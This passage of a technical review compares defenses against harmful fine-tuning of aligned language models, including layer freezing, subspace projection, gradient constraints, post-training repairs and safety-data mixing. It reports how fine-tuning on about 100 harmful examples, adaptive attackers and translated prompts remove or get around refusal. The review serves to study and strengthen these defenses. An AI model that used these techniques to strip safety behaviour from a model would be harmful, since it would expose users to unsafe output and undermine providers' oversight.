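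In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) dropped both assumptions. They fine-tuned six aligned models from four families on 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, repeating each run with three random seeds. Most runs used a LoRA adapter. A response counted as a refusal only if it contained a standard refusal phrase and was fluent. With nothing frozen, this training cut the refusal rate on AdvBench from over 90% to 6% or less in every model.

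Before testing a defense, the researchers used activation patching to look for the part of each model that the training had damaged. They ran the original and damaged models on the same text. At one chosen layer, they replaced the damaged model's hidden state at every position with the original's, then let the damaged model's remaining layers finish the computation. They repeated this for each new word piece the model produced. If the damaged model now refuses, its upper layers can still produce a refusal when they receive an undamaged input.

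On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, patching at layer 12 gave refusal rates of only 0 to 5%, while patching at layer 15 gave 77 to 91%. Lee and colleagues define the transition depth as the shallowest measured layer at which patching gives at least half the refusal rate of patching the last layer. They tested only about every third layer, so the depth is approximate. To check that the content of the patch mattered, they instead inserted the original model's hidden state for a harmless prompt, and the refusal rate on Llama never exceeded 10%.

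The damaged models still encoded whether a request was harmful. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the original models' hidden states to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the damaged models. Depending on the model, layer and seed, it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one between 75% and 99.5% of the time. Alignment contributes little to this ability, because classifiers trained on three models that had never been aligned did almost as well as those trained on their aligned versions. This contradicts Li and colleagues' inference from the missing gap that unaligned models can't tell the two kinds of question apart. The angle between two vectors probably misses a difference that a trained classifier can find.

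### Repeating the attack with the layers frozen

The patching result suggests freezing every layer up to the transition depth as a defense. The layers above would then always receive the same hidden state that the patch supplied, and the damaged model refused when given that state. Lee and colleagues tested this by freezing those layers and training the rest on the same kind of harmful examples. As a matched control, they froze the same number of layers at the top of the network instead. They used a separate model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, to classify responses as safe or unsafe.

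| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal rate, before training / after training with freeze | Unsafe rate, nothing frozen | Unsafe rate, freeze | Unsafe rate, matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | first 18 of 32 | 92–96% / 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | first 16 of 32 | 99–100% / 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | first 17 of 32 | 99–100% / 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
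| OLMo-2-13B | first 21 of 40 | 99–100% / 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | first 32 of 48 | 97–99% / 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | first 40 of 48 | 91–93% / 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

The refusal rate fell to nearly zero in all six models, even in Yi, where only 8 of the 48 layers were trainable. Full fine-tuning of Llama with the same layers frozen gave the same result, so the adapter was not the cause.

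This is consistent with the patching experiment because the two involve different upper layers. The original model is U(L(x)), where L is the part up to the transition depth and U is the part above it. Harmful training with nothing frozen changes these to L′ and U′. Patching shows that U′(L(x)) refuses, so the changes to the upper part are not enough to remove refusal by themselves. Training with L frozen produces a different upper part, U″, and U″(L(x)) complies. Patching shows how one particular training run removed refusal, but it can't rule out that training would remove it another way if L were frozen.

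Lee and colleagues describe the trainer as someone who knows which layers are frozen. That knowledge seems to make little difference here, because the examples are of the same kind and ordinary training gets around the frozen layers without it. A customer who had never heard of safety layers could presumably do the same damage by uploading the same 100 examples.

They also froze the exact blocks that Li and colleagues had published, in the same four models, and used full fine-tuning as SPPFT does. After training on 100 harmful examples, refusal rates fell from at least 93% to between 0% and 19%. A control that froze an equally wide block higher up did about as well in every model. In gemma, where the position of the frozen block had made a clear difference on normal data, refusal rates were 12 to 19% with the published block and 4 to 15% with the control.

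### What the freeze still achieved

The refusal rate understates how much freezing helped. As measured by Llama-Guard, freezing the lower layers made all six models less harmful, while the matched control had little effect in most of them. For Llama-3.1 the improvement was small, between 2% and 10% of the safety lost on this measure. For OLMo-2-13B it was between about 30% and 75%, depending on how the seeds are paired.

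Many of the models' responses had changed to something between refusal and compliance. The share of responses that contained no standard refusal phrase but were safe according to Llama-Guard was 7% without the freeze and 30% with it. Nearly all of these were fluent, and two thirds included an explicit legal or ethical warning. Asked to teach people how to harass others online, one model replied, "No, it's best to be respectful and kind". A person would probably call that a refusal, but it contains none of the standard phrases.

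Freezing more layers worked better in some models. When Lee and colleagues trained only the last two layers of OLMo-2-7B, its refusal rate stayed at 33 to 50%, and when they trained only the last layer, it stayed at 66 to 73%. OLMo-2-13B kept 71 to 78% with two trainable layers and 90 to 96% with one, and with one layer Llama-Guard found no unsafe responses. Training only the first one or two layers instead protected both models less. In the other four models, training a single layer reduced the refusal rate to 13% or less, although Qwen's responses were almost never unsafe. These runs used only harmful examples, so they don't show whether training one layer is enough to learn a customer's task. The ordinary freeze also preserved much of the refusal in several models when the training data contained only a few harmful examples.

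### Where the damage moved

Lee and colleagues then patched the models they had trained with frozen layers. In Llama-3.1, the transition had been at layer 15 with nothing frozen. Freezing layers 0 to 5 left it there, because training could still change layer 15. Freezing layers 0 to 17 moved it to layer 27 in two runs and layer 28 in the third. In those runs, patching at layers 18, 21 and 24 restored nothing, even though training could change those layers. Freezing up to layer 23 moved the transition to layer 29 or higher.

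Some upward movement of the transition is inevitable, because the trained and original models are identical below the frozen boundary and patching there changes nothing. In Llama, the transition appeared ten layers above the boundary, close to the output, which is more informative than the upward movement alone. Lee and colleagues confirmed the location by patching in the opposite direction. When they inserted the damaged model's hidden state into the original at layer 28, the refusal rate fell from over 90% to zero, while the state of a model fine-tuned on harmless data left it at 78 to 85%.

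The evidence that damage "relocates" is weaker for the other five models, which were each tested with only one frozen boundary. In Tulu, the transition moved from layer 15 to layer 17, two layers above the boundary. In OLMo-2-7B, it moved to layer 18, where it had already appeared in one of the three runs without a freeze. All five models lost their refusal despite the freeze, but none showed a long jump like Llama's.

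In another set of runs, Lee and colleagues trained only the four lowest layers. Refusal rates fell to between 0% and 32% across the six models, and at least half of the responses were unsafe. SPPFT freezes a block in the middle of the network, and every block that Li and colleagues published leaves at least the six lowest layers free to change. Choosing the edges of a middle block more carefully is therefore unlikely to fix the problem.

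### Which claim the re-test refutes

Li and colleagues' main result concerns customers whose data contain no harmful requests. Lee and colleagues did not repeat those experiments, so they have not shown that SPPFT fails such customers. The shares of 83% to 99% still stand, although they come from one research group testing its own method. Lee and colleagues also describe the original evaluation as limited to ordinary and backdoor data, but it included mixtures with malicious examples and reverse DPO runs. SPPFT gave only partial protection in those tests too, which fits the re-test better than the original conclusion.

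The re-test refutes a broader claim that a defender can secure refusal by finding the layers a model uses for it and freezing them. Li and colleagues wrote that the provider's goal is to keep a model safe "regardless of the type of data provided by users". SPPFT did not achieve this in any of their four models once the data contained 100 harmful examples. Li and colleagues could answer that a content filter should have stopped those examples. But then the protection would come from the filter, and the moderation tool that Qi and colleagues tested missed most harmful instructions.

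The training loss could plausibly explain the difference. Training on ordinary data erodes refusal only as a side effect, so freezing the layers where the erosion arises may be enough to prevent it. Harmful data directly reward the model for answering harmful requests, so training keeps changing the unfrozen weights until the model complies. The implicit data fit this explanation, since they reward an agreeable opening but only on harmless questions, and SPPFT prevented over 90% of the erosion they caused. Nobody has yet tested the explanation by tracing the damage from ordinary data as Lee and colleagues did for harmful data.

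### Constraining the output instead

Some newer defenses leave the inside of the network free to change. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Anchor* that a large model has so many spare parameters that training can satisfy almost any internal constraint and still restore harmful behavior.

They tested this by training models on harmful examples under tight constraints. In one run, they kept the weights close to their original values. Between training steps 60 and 600, the distance from those values hardly changed (0.90 to 0.88), but the share of harmful responses rose from 8% to 73%. Learning a harmless task normally moves the weights by more than 2 on the same scale. In another run, they limited how far the hidden states could drift, and the share of harmful responses rose from 12% to 59% while the drift stayed nearly constant. Confining the update to a small, randomly chosen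 subspace did not stop the training in any trial.

Their own method constrains the final hidden state, h. A model scores each possible next token t by multiplying h with a fixed vector for that token:

score(t) = h · wₜ

However the layers below have changed, they can affect the next token only through h. Before fine-tuning, the provider records h at the end of a few harmful prompts, called safety anchors, for which the aligned model is about to refuse. During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty for moving away from those records:

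total loss = task loss + λ · average over anchors of ‖h − h_original‖²

Lu and colleagues set λ, the weight of the penalty relative to the customer's task, to 50. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with eight anchors for 20 passes over mixtures of ordinary task data and 10% harmful examples. Averaged over four tasks, 70.7% of responses to harmful requests were harmful without a defense, 25.1% with the best competing method, and 5.7% with the anchors. The average task score was 78.17 with the anchors and 78.07 without a defense. A single anchor kept the harmful share below 10%.

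The bottleneck argument strictly holds only for the anchor prompts. Other harmful requests are protected only to the extent that the model treats them like anchors, and in these experiments the anchors, the harmful training examples and the test requests all came from separate parts of one collection, BeaverTails. The anchors also fix only the start of a response, so the method relies on the model continuing a refusal once it has begun. In the main comparison, the trainer used the ordinary loss on standard data and did not try to work around the anchors. Lee and colleagues' test would be a natural next step.

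### Repairing two layers after training

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, repair the model after the customer's training has damaged it. Their method doesn't require any layer to withstand training, though they don't argue from redundancy. They begin with a variant of the scaling test from SPPFT, strengthening and weakening one layer at a time and counting refusals of harmless questions. Strengthening some layers increased refusals, while strengthening others reduced them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the layers with the largest effects in each direction, 13 and 12, were adjacent.

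After fine-tuning, the provider trains a small adapter on those two layers, using 100 harmful requests with safe responses. When a question arrives, the system compares the question's hidden state with those of known harmful and harmless prompts. It switches the adapter on only if the question is closer to the harmful ones, so the customer's model answers ordinary questions without the adapter. Lee and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts still differed in their damaged models, which helps explain how such a switch can work.

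SLDR cut the average harmful rate from 11.54% to 0.08% in Llama-3.1 models trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, with 0 to 20% harmful examples mixed in. Accuracy on the reviews was 92.32%, compared with 92.39% without the defense. In Mistral-7B, the harmful rate fell from 49.4% to 0.1%.

The choice of layers contributed little to these results. When Zhang and colleagues trained the adapter on every layer except the two they had selected, the harmful rate was 0.9% in Qwen2.5 and 0.2% in Mistral, compared with 0.2% and 0.1% for the selected pair. They take the difference in Qwen as support for their selection, but Qwen's rate was only 3.2% without any defense. Other measures of which layers matter for safety also disagree with theirs. One published measure shared two of SLDR's top five layers in Llama-3.1, and two others shared none. Refusal seems easy to restore in many different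 layers, and harmful training can also remove it in many.

The switch may be a weak point. It separated harmful requests from news articles perfectly, but the two differ in much more than harmfulness. When the researchers translated harmful requests into Zulu, the defended model still gave unsafe responses to 61.5% of them, compared with 66.8% without the defense. SLDR also works only while the provider runs the model and controls the switch.

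### Five checks for a defense based on location

Lee and colleagues turn their failures, including those of a repair that removes the largest components of a weight update, into five checks:

1. Test the defense against a trainer who knows how it works, since both the layer freeze and the repair ended with a refusal rate of zero under such a test.
2. Report the range of harmful examples over which the defense works, because the freeze on Llama held with five and had failed by 100.
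3. Measure refusals of harmless requests as well, because one repair restored a refusal rate of 98% but also made the model refuse 66% of plainly harmless prompts.
4. Compare the defense with a matched control, since simply shrinking the weight update worked as well against adaptive attackers as projecting it onto a supposed safety subspace.
5. Give the defender a way to notice when the protection has failed, because a detector built for this purpose caught only 3 of 14 failed repairs.

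## Protecting a subspace: GuardSpace and the test of whether safety has one

Freezing a layer prevents any change to its weights, whereas a subspace method lets every weight change but blocks certain combinations of changes. The hope is that the model can learn the customer's task through the combinations still allowed, while whatever produces refusals stays unchanged.

### Keeping an update out of a subspace

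Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and suppose that harmful requests always reach it as multiples of (1, 1). Training proposes this update, with a semicolon between the rows:

ΔW = (4 2; 0 2)

For the harmful input (1, 1), the update would change the layer's output by (6, 2). To prevent this, the defender multiplies the update on the right by a projector P, a matrix that removes the part of any input that lies along (1, 1):

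P = (0.5 −0.5; −0.5 0.5), so ΔW·P = (1 −1; −1 1)

The harmful input now changes the output by (0, 0), while a harmless input of (3, 1) changes it by (2, −2), so the layer can still learn something. A harmful request that the defender did not foresee might be represented as (1, 1.2), which would change the output by (−0.2, 0.2), compared with (6.4, 2.4) without the projector.

Multiplying on the left instead gives P·ΔW = (2 0; −2 0). This update can no longer move the output along (1, 1) for any input, but the harmful input (1, 1) still changes the output by (2, −2). Projecting on the right, as GuardSpace does, therefore protects the layer's response to chosen inputs. Safe LoRA, which introduced projection onto an alignment subspace, projects on the left and so protects chosen directions in the layer's output.

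### How GuardSpace works

GuardSpace, the method in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), starts by running several hundred harmful prompts through the aligned model. For each linear layer, it collects the input vectors as the columns of a matrix X and computes C = XXᵀ, which measures how large those vectors are along each input direction. It then uses C to choose the adapter's starting values and restrict its training.

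GuardSpace gets the starting values for the LoRA matrices B and A from a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of components, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength (its singular value). Decomposing WC ranks the components of the layer W by how much they contribute to its response to harmful prompts. GuardSpace then undoes the multiplication by C, freezes the strong components as "safety-relevant" and builds B and A from the 128 weakest.

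The restriction comes from the eigenvectors of C with an eigenvalue of zero. These are input directions that none of the sampled harmful prompts uses, and together they form the null space. With these eigenvectors as the columns of Q, the projector is P = QQᵀ, and the layer computes

(W′ + BAP)x, where W′ = W − B₀A₀P

B and A start at B₀ and A₀, so the model behaves exactly as before when training begins. Since PX = 0, the layer's output for the sampled harmful prompts is W′X = WX, whatever values B and A take later.

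This guarantee covers only the vectors that arise while the model reads the sampled prompts, not those that arise while it writes its answers. It also requires eigenvalues of exactly zero. Many layers of Llama-2-7B take inputs with 4,096 dimensions, and 520 prompts of ten word pieces each would supply 5,200 vectors, probably enough to leave no eigenvalue at exactly zero. An implementation would then have to treat small eigenvalues as zero, which makes the protection approximate.

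### GuardSpace's results

The main experiment fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on SST-2, on AGNews (news articles sorted by topic) and on GSM8K. The harmful score is the share of the model's answers to unseen malicious prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe. The strongest competing method, AsFT, penalizes any part of the update that departs from the difference between the aligned model and its unaligned version.

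| Method | SST-2 harmful score | AGNews harmful score | GSM8K harmful score | Average harmful score | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.40% | 35.80% |
| Plain LoRA | 48.0% | 17.6% | 56.0% | 40.53% | 67.53% |
| Safe LoRA | 11.2% | 5.6% | 36.0% | 17.60% | 64.68% |
| SafeInstr | 9.2% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 14.53% | 65.65% |
| AsFT | 6.0% | 4.0% | 14.4% | 8.13% | 67.87% |
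| GuardSpace | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.6% | 2.40% | 69.75% |

On average, GuardSpace prevented all of the erosion and AsFT prevented 85%. However, these averages come from training sets in which 100 of the 1,000 examples were harmful, so they do not show how well the methods work when a customer's data is harmless. In the only run with purely harmless data, which used GSM8K, the harmful score was 8.8% with plain LoRA, 2.8% with GuardSpace and 2.4% with AsFT. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 0.4 points, which suggests a test of 250 prompts, so the two defenses probably differed by a single answer. GuardSpace did better than AsFT only when the data contained harmful examples, and its score stayed below 4% with up to 20% harmful data.

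Some of the methods compared with GuardSpace also had weak setups. SafeInstr received about ten safety examples, a tenth of the number of harmful ones. Plain LoRA used adapters of rank 8, while GuardSpace started from 128 components, so a larger adapter may explain part of GuardSpace's gain in accuracy. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, SafeInstr matched GuardSpace's harmful score of 2.8% and solved more of the mathematics problems (76.2% compared with 70.2%).

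Most of GuardSpace's protection came from its projector when each part was removed in turn, on GSM8K with 10% harmful data. With the projector but ordinary starting values, the harmful score was 5.2%. With the special starting values but no projector, it was 52.0%, only slightly better than the 56.0% of plain LoRA. The projector alone therefore prevented 95% of the erosion, while freezing the components that the method had labeled safety-relevant prevented about 7% by itself.

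Zhang, Yang and colleagues also built the projector from other collections of prompts, with similar results. Using 120 prompts left a harmful score of 24.8%, and using more than about 220 lowered it to between 4% and 6%. More prompts take up more directions and leave the adapter fewer, so part of the improvement could come from the tighter restriction. No run tested this with a projector built from harmless prompts or a random one of equal size. The training data were also standard sets, and none were designed to get around the projector.

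### Looking for a subspace specific to safety

Many subspace defenses assume that alignment changes a model along directions specific to safety. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

They built candidate subspaces from two weight updates. The alignment update is the published aligned model minus its unaligned base. The safety update comes from fine-tuning the base only on safe answers from BeaverTails. They decomposed each update separately for each weight matrix and used the k strongest output directions as the subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned and safety-tuned models on 20,000 mathematics problems, on 4,000 harmful examples, or on a mixture containing 20% harmful data, and projected the resulting updates onto the subspace or out of it. As controls, they used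 k randomly chosen directions from the same decomposition and the strongest directions of a random matrix.

The candidate subspace did not capture a larger share of harmful updates than of useful ones. The share of an update's squared size that survived projection grew in proportion to k, both for the two kinds of update and for the random controls. However, the strongest alignment directions carried more of an update's effect on behavior than random directions with the same share of its size. Ponkshe and colleagues found this for mathematical ability after useful training and for harmfulness after harmful training. They conclude that the model's behavior is generally sensitive to these directions, and that safety is entangled with general learning.

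The table shows results for the contaminated mixture with half of the directions kept. Harmfulness is the average rating, from 1 to 5, of answers to AdvBench.

| Model | Math accuracy: before / full update | Math accuracy: strongest half / random half | Harmfulness: before / full update | Harmfulness: strongest half / random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.55 / 0.53 | 1.55 / 2.16 | 1.80 / 1.63 |
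| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.61 / 0.73 | 0.65 / 0.64 | 1.47 / 1.99 | 1.69 / 1.62 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.74 / 0.81 | 0.75 / 0.76 | 1.30 / 1.96 | 1.60 / 1.46 |

In the two smaller models, the strongest half preserved more of both effects. In the 7B model, it preserved more of the harmfulness but no more of the mathematics, as one would expect if the directions had some specific link to safety. But the differences are small, and accuracy in that model had only seven points to gain. When the researchers instead removed the strongest directions from the contaminated update, mathematical ability fell faster than with random removals, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate. A defender needs the removal to reduce harmfulness while preserving mathematical ability.

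A safety subspace might still exist somewhere outside these candidates. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues measured how far the main directions of different updates coincide. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span two subspaces with k₁ and k₂ dimensions, then

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. For random subspaces in d dimensions it averages max(k₁, k₂)/d, or about 0.002 for two ten-dimensional subspaces among 4,096 dimensions.

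Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance would predict, but the pattern did not fit a safety subspace. In the aligned models, the update from harmful training overlapped most with the mathematics update, not the alignment update. In the safety-tuned models, the safety update also overlapped most with the mathematics update, even though the harmful and safe examples both came from BeaverTails. Similarly, the hidden states for two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics questions.

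### Conflicting gradients

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines the gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the weights, rather than finished updates. It computes a safety gradient from harmful requests paired with refusals and a utility gradient from the customer's data.

The safety gradient is concentrated in a few directions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its ten strongest directions accounted for 85% of its squared size, compared with 45% for mathematics and 35% for code. Results were similar for Mistral and Qwen. This may be partly because refusals are short and similar to one another. Computing gradients from a stock phrase unrelated to safety would show how much of the concentration comes from that similarity and brevity.

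The two gradients also tended to oppose each other. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions, was strongly negative when the training data were harmful. With mathematics and code, it fluctuated around zero but was negative more often than positive. A single refusal was also enough to recover the main directions of the safety gradient. The subspace it produced had an overlap of more than 0.8 with the subspace from a full batch, measured with essentially the same formula as above.

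Their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), computes both gradients at every step, using one fixed refusal for the safety gradient gₛ. A step of size η along the utility gradient gᵤ changes the loss on that refusal by approximately

−η · (gₛ · gᵤ)

If the product gₛ · gᵤ is positive or zero, the step does not make the refusal less likely, and SPF leaves it alone. If the product is negative, SPF removes the utility gradient's components along the strongest directions of the safety gradient, about ten per weight matrix. The approximation ignores curvature, so small increases in the safety loss can still accumulate over many steps. The theoretical bound on this drift shrinks with the learning rate, but it applies to the safety loss, not to the harmful rate.

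The table gives harmful rates after five passes over the data, with plain fine-tuning and then with SPF.

| Model (harmful rate before training) | 100 harmful examples | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (1.5%) | 95.5% / 1.9% | 7.6% / 0.0% | 28.5% / 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 (23.6%) | 98.5% / 24.0% | 29.4% / 1.8% | 34.5% / 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (12.1%) | 98.8% / 12.4% | 14.5% / 0.3% | 21.8% / 1.5% |

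With harmful data, SPF prevented more than 99% of the erosion in all three models. After training on mathematics and code, the models were safer than before, which is surprising because SPF only removes parts of the update. This is probably because SPF keeps the steps that happen to strengthen refusal and corrects those that weaken it, so the two kinds of step no longer cancel out. This could also increase over-refusal.

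### Penalizing movement along refusal directions

A related method, *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026), constrains the hidden states. It builds on earlier findings that a few directions in the hidden state control refusal. The paper describes these as a cone, meaning all combinations of the directions with weights of zero or more. During fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples, harmful prompts activated the original cone less and less, the cone rotated, and the harmful rate rose along with both changes.

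RefusalGuard leaves the model's weights frozen and trains small modules that edit the hidden state h at selected layers. If P_ref projects onto the span of the refusal directions, training adds a penalty proportional to

‖P_ref(h_edited − h)‖²

The penalty is soft, so the edits may enter the refusal subspace if that improves task performance enough. It also applies to the customer's training examples, so it helps on harmful prompts only if the modules edit them in a similar way. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri report harmful rates comparable to those of the original aligned models, and larger reductions than competing methods on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

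The number of directions needed to restore refusal seems to depend on the model. Lee and colleagues measured the difference between the hidden states of an original and a damaged model, then put back only the strongest direction of that difference. In OLMo-2-13B, this restored 89% to 100% of the refusal that the full difference restored. In Llama-3.1-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, it restored at most 39%.

### Whether the findings contradict each other

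Most of these findings are compatible because they concern different things. The safety gradient can lie in a few directions that are not specific to safety. Two gradients can oppose each other only if they share directions, since gradients in perpendicular subspaces have a cosine similarity of zero. The overlap measure ignores signs, so the updates (1, 0) and (−1, 0) overlap completely even though they point in opposite directions. The conflict that Zhang, Ma and colleagues report is therefore to be expected if safety and usefulness are entangled as Ponkshe and colleagues describe.

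Harmful and harmless prompts can likewise be distinguishable inside the model even when their hidden states span overlapping subspaces. For example, points of the form (1, t) and points of the form (−1, t) each span the whole plane, yet the sign of the first coordinate separates them perfectly. This is why Lee and colleagues could train a simple classifier to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. The measurements by Ponkshe and colleagues therefore support the claim that safety has no subspace to itself, but not their broader conclusion that it is "not linearly separable".

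GuardSpace doesn't depend on such a subspace either. Its projector works if harmful prompts leave some input directions unused and the model can learn the task in those. The overlap measurements mostly concern the strongest directions, so harmful prompts and mathematics questions can share these while the adapter learns from the weaker ones. The overlap findings cast doubt on whether the components GuardSpace freezes are "safety-relevant", but those components contributed little to its results.

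Ponkshe and colleagues expect projection to reduce harmfulness only by reducing usefulness about as much, whereas GuardSpace and SPF report almost no loss of usefulness. This difference is probably due to when projection is applied. Ponkshe and colleagues remove directions from a finished update, which destroys whatever the model had learned there. GuardSpace and SPF restrict the update during training, so the model can still learn the task another way. Models trained on harmful data got around frozen layers in much the same way, so it is also important to test these methods against someone who knows the restriction.

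### Removing the largest directions after training

Lee and colleagues ran such a test on a repair applied to the weights after fine-tuning. For each weight matrix, a rank-16 LoRA update is a sum of up to 16 components, which can be ranked by singular value. The repair deletes the two with the largest singular values and uses no safety data.

The researchers first trained adapters on the four attention matrices of each layer, for three passes over 5 to 100 harmful examples. Wherever this training had removed refusal, deleting the top two components restored the refusal rate to between 76% and 100% in Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. In a subset of runs on three of the models, the deletion also restored refusal on two other test sets, to 81% on HarmBench and 82% on StrongREJECT, compared with 88% and 94% for the original models. In these runs, the repaired models did not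 refuse more harmless requests than before.

Deleting two random components never brought refusal above 26%, but this is a weak control. The two strongest components usually hold well over half of an update's squared size, and two random ones hold much less, so the comparison does not separate the effect of which directions are removed from the effect of how much is removed.

Ordinary changes to the training weakened the repair. On Llama-3.1-8B with 100 harmful examples, the repair restored 99% of the original refusal rate when the adapter covered four matrices per layer and training ran for three passes. It restored 74% when the adapter covered seven matrices, and 35% when training also ran for eight passes. Longer training made the whole update much larger, and the part left after the repair was about three times as large after eight passes as after one. The update had not become more diffuse,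 since the share in its top two components grew slightly.

After an attacker adapted the training to this repair, the repaired Llama refused none of the harmful requests, and Llama-Guard rated 94% to 98% of its answers unsafe.

Lee and colleagues built a detector for failed repairs that measures how evenly an update is spread across its components. They set its threshold using 75 harmless fine-tunes of Llama, so that it would falsely flag about 5% of them. The repair failed on 14 of 26 attacks that had removed refusal, meaning it restored less than 80% of the original refusal rate. The detector caught 3 of these failures, all from the attacker just described. It missed one run by another adaptive attacker and all ten failures after ordinary harmful training, whose scores were typical of harmless fine-tunes.

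### Projection compared with shrinkage

Projecting an update also makes it smaller, and a smaller update does less damage whatever its direction. A norm-matched control separates the two effects. If D is the original update and CD the projected one, the control is

D · ‖CD‖ / ‖D‖

The control update has the same size as the projected update but keeps the original direction. If it restores as much refusal as the projection does, the choice of direction had no measurable effect.

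Lee and colleagues applied this control to a projection modeled on Safe LoRA, again on Llama-3.1-8B with 100 harmful examples. Before training, the model refused 92% to 96% of the test requests.

| Repair | Ordinary training, seven matrices, five passes | Ordinary training, attention only, three passes | Two adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0–6% |
| Projection | 88–96% | 80–94% | 92–98% |
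| Shrinkage to the same size | 48–78% | 28–70% | 92–98% |
| Projection onto a random subspace | 2–36% | 2–22% | 44–96% |

After ordinary harmful training, projection clearly beat shrinkage, so the alignment direction contributed. This seems to conflict with the finding of Ponkshe and colleagues that the part of a harmful update in the alignment directions is especially potent, but they compared that part with random parts of the update, not with a scaled-down copy of the whole. All three results can hold if, relative to size, the full harmful direction does the most damage, the part along the alignment directions does less, and random parts do the least.

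Against the adaptive attackers, projection only matched shrinkage. These attackers had tried to defeat the removal of the top two components, and nobody in this experiment attacked the projection itself. Their updates were less than half as large as those from five passes of ordinary training, and cutting such an update to about a tenth of its size leaves very little of it in any direction. Both repairs restored refusal to its original level, so projection had no room to do better. The result therefore shows that a defender would not have needed the alignment direction against these attackers, but not that the direction is useless against them. The strongest setting kept only 8% to 17% of the update, and because the training data were entirely harmful, the experiment does not show how much of a customer's task would survive such a cut.

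## Mixing safety examples into the training data: the baseline to beat

A provider can also preserve refusal by training on it. In safety-data mixing, the provider adds harmful requests paired with safe answers to the customer's examples, then fine-tunes as usual. This gives the training objective the term for refusal that it otherwise lacks. For a training set in which safety examples make up a share r, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, write the objective as

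average loss on the customer's examples + λ · average loss on the safety examples, where λ = r / (1 − r)

With 10% safety data, λ is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11.

A provider can mix in safety examples without knowing which parts of the model make it safe. Mixing works with any fine-tuning job, whether it uses full fine-tuning or an adapter, and the finished model takes no more compute to run. It also avoids the problem that made freezing layers fail, because the loss on a safety example rises whenever the model becomes less likely to refuse it, whichever weights changed. Methods that protect particular weights are harder to build and check, so they should do better than mixing to be worth using.

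Bianchi and colleagues introduced this method in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), and later papers call it SafeInstr. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original study found safety data equal to at most 5% of the task data was enough to maintain safe behavior, while larger shares could make a model refuse harmless requests. Many later comparisons use a similar proportion of safety data.

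### Replay compared with constraints on the weights

Alssum and colleagues treat the loss of safety as a continual learning problem, in which a model must learn several tasks in turn without forgetting the earlier ones. Alignment is the first task and the customer's job is the second. The researchers aligned the base version of Llama-2-7B using 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on school mathematics, film reviews or code, and compared several defenses under the same training settings.

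One of these, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), is a softer version of freezing the safety weights. It adds a penalty for moving each weight θᵢ away from its value in the aligned model:

Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ,safe)²

Fᵢ estimates how sensitive the safety loss is to that weight, so the important weights are the most expensive to change.

Dark experience replay (DER) instead keeps a small store of safety examples and trains on them alongside the customer's data. For each example, it also records the aligned model's logits, the raw scores it gives every possible next token. During fine-tuning, DER penalizes the squared difference between the current logits and the recorded ones. Training on an ordinary safety example only makes one refusal more likely, whereas matching the logits also pushes the model toward the scores that the aligned model gave to other continuations. The store held 250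 examples for mathematics and reviews and 500 for code, equal to 5% of the task data in each case.

On harmless data, plain fine-tuning produced harmful rates of 66.0% for mathematics, 46.4% for code and 6.2% for reviews. EWC lowered these to 44.8%, 8.7% and 1.6%, but the share of programming problems that the model solved fell from 20.7% to 8.5%. EWC might have done better with a differently tuned penalty. DER brought all three harmful rates below 1%. Task performance fell by 1.0 to 2.8 points with DER, and the largest drop slightly exceeded the paper's stated upper limit of two points.

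The researchers did not run SafeInstr on harmless data. The nearest substitute is Refresh, which trains on stored refusals but adds a brief unlearning step before each update. With Refresh, the harmful rate never exceeded 0.2%, but accuracy on the reviews fell from 95.4% to 87.3%.

The second experiment replaced a tenth of the task data with harmful requests and compliant answers. Each cell gives the harmful rate, then the task score.

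| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 76.7% / 22.4% | 78.3% / 94.5% | 86.9% / 20.1% |
| Safe LoRA | 24.4% / 23.0% | 72.4% / 94.7% | 35.5% / 18.3% |
| A-GEM | 16.6% / 20.6% | 15.0% / 94.6% | 6.8% / 17.7% |
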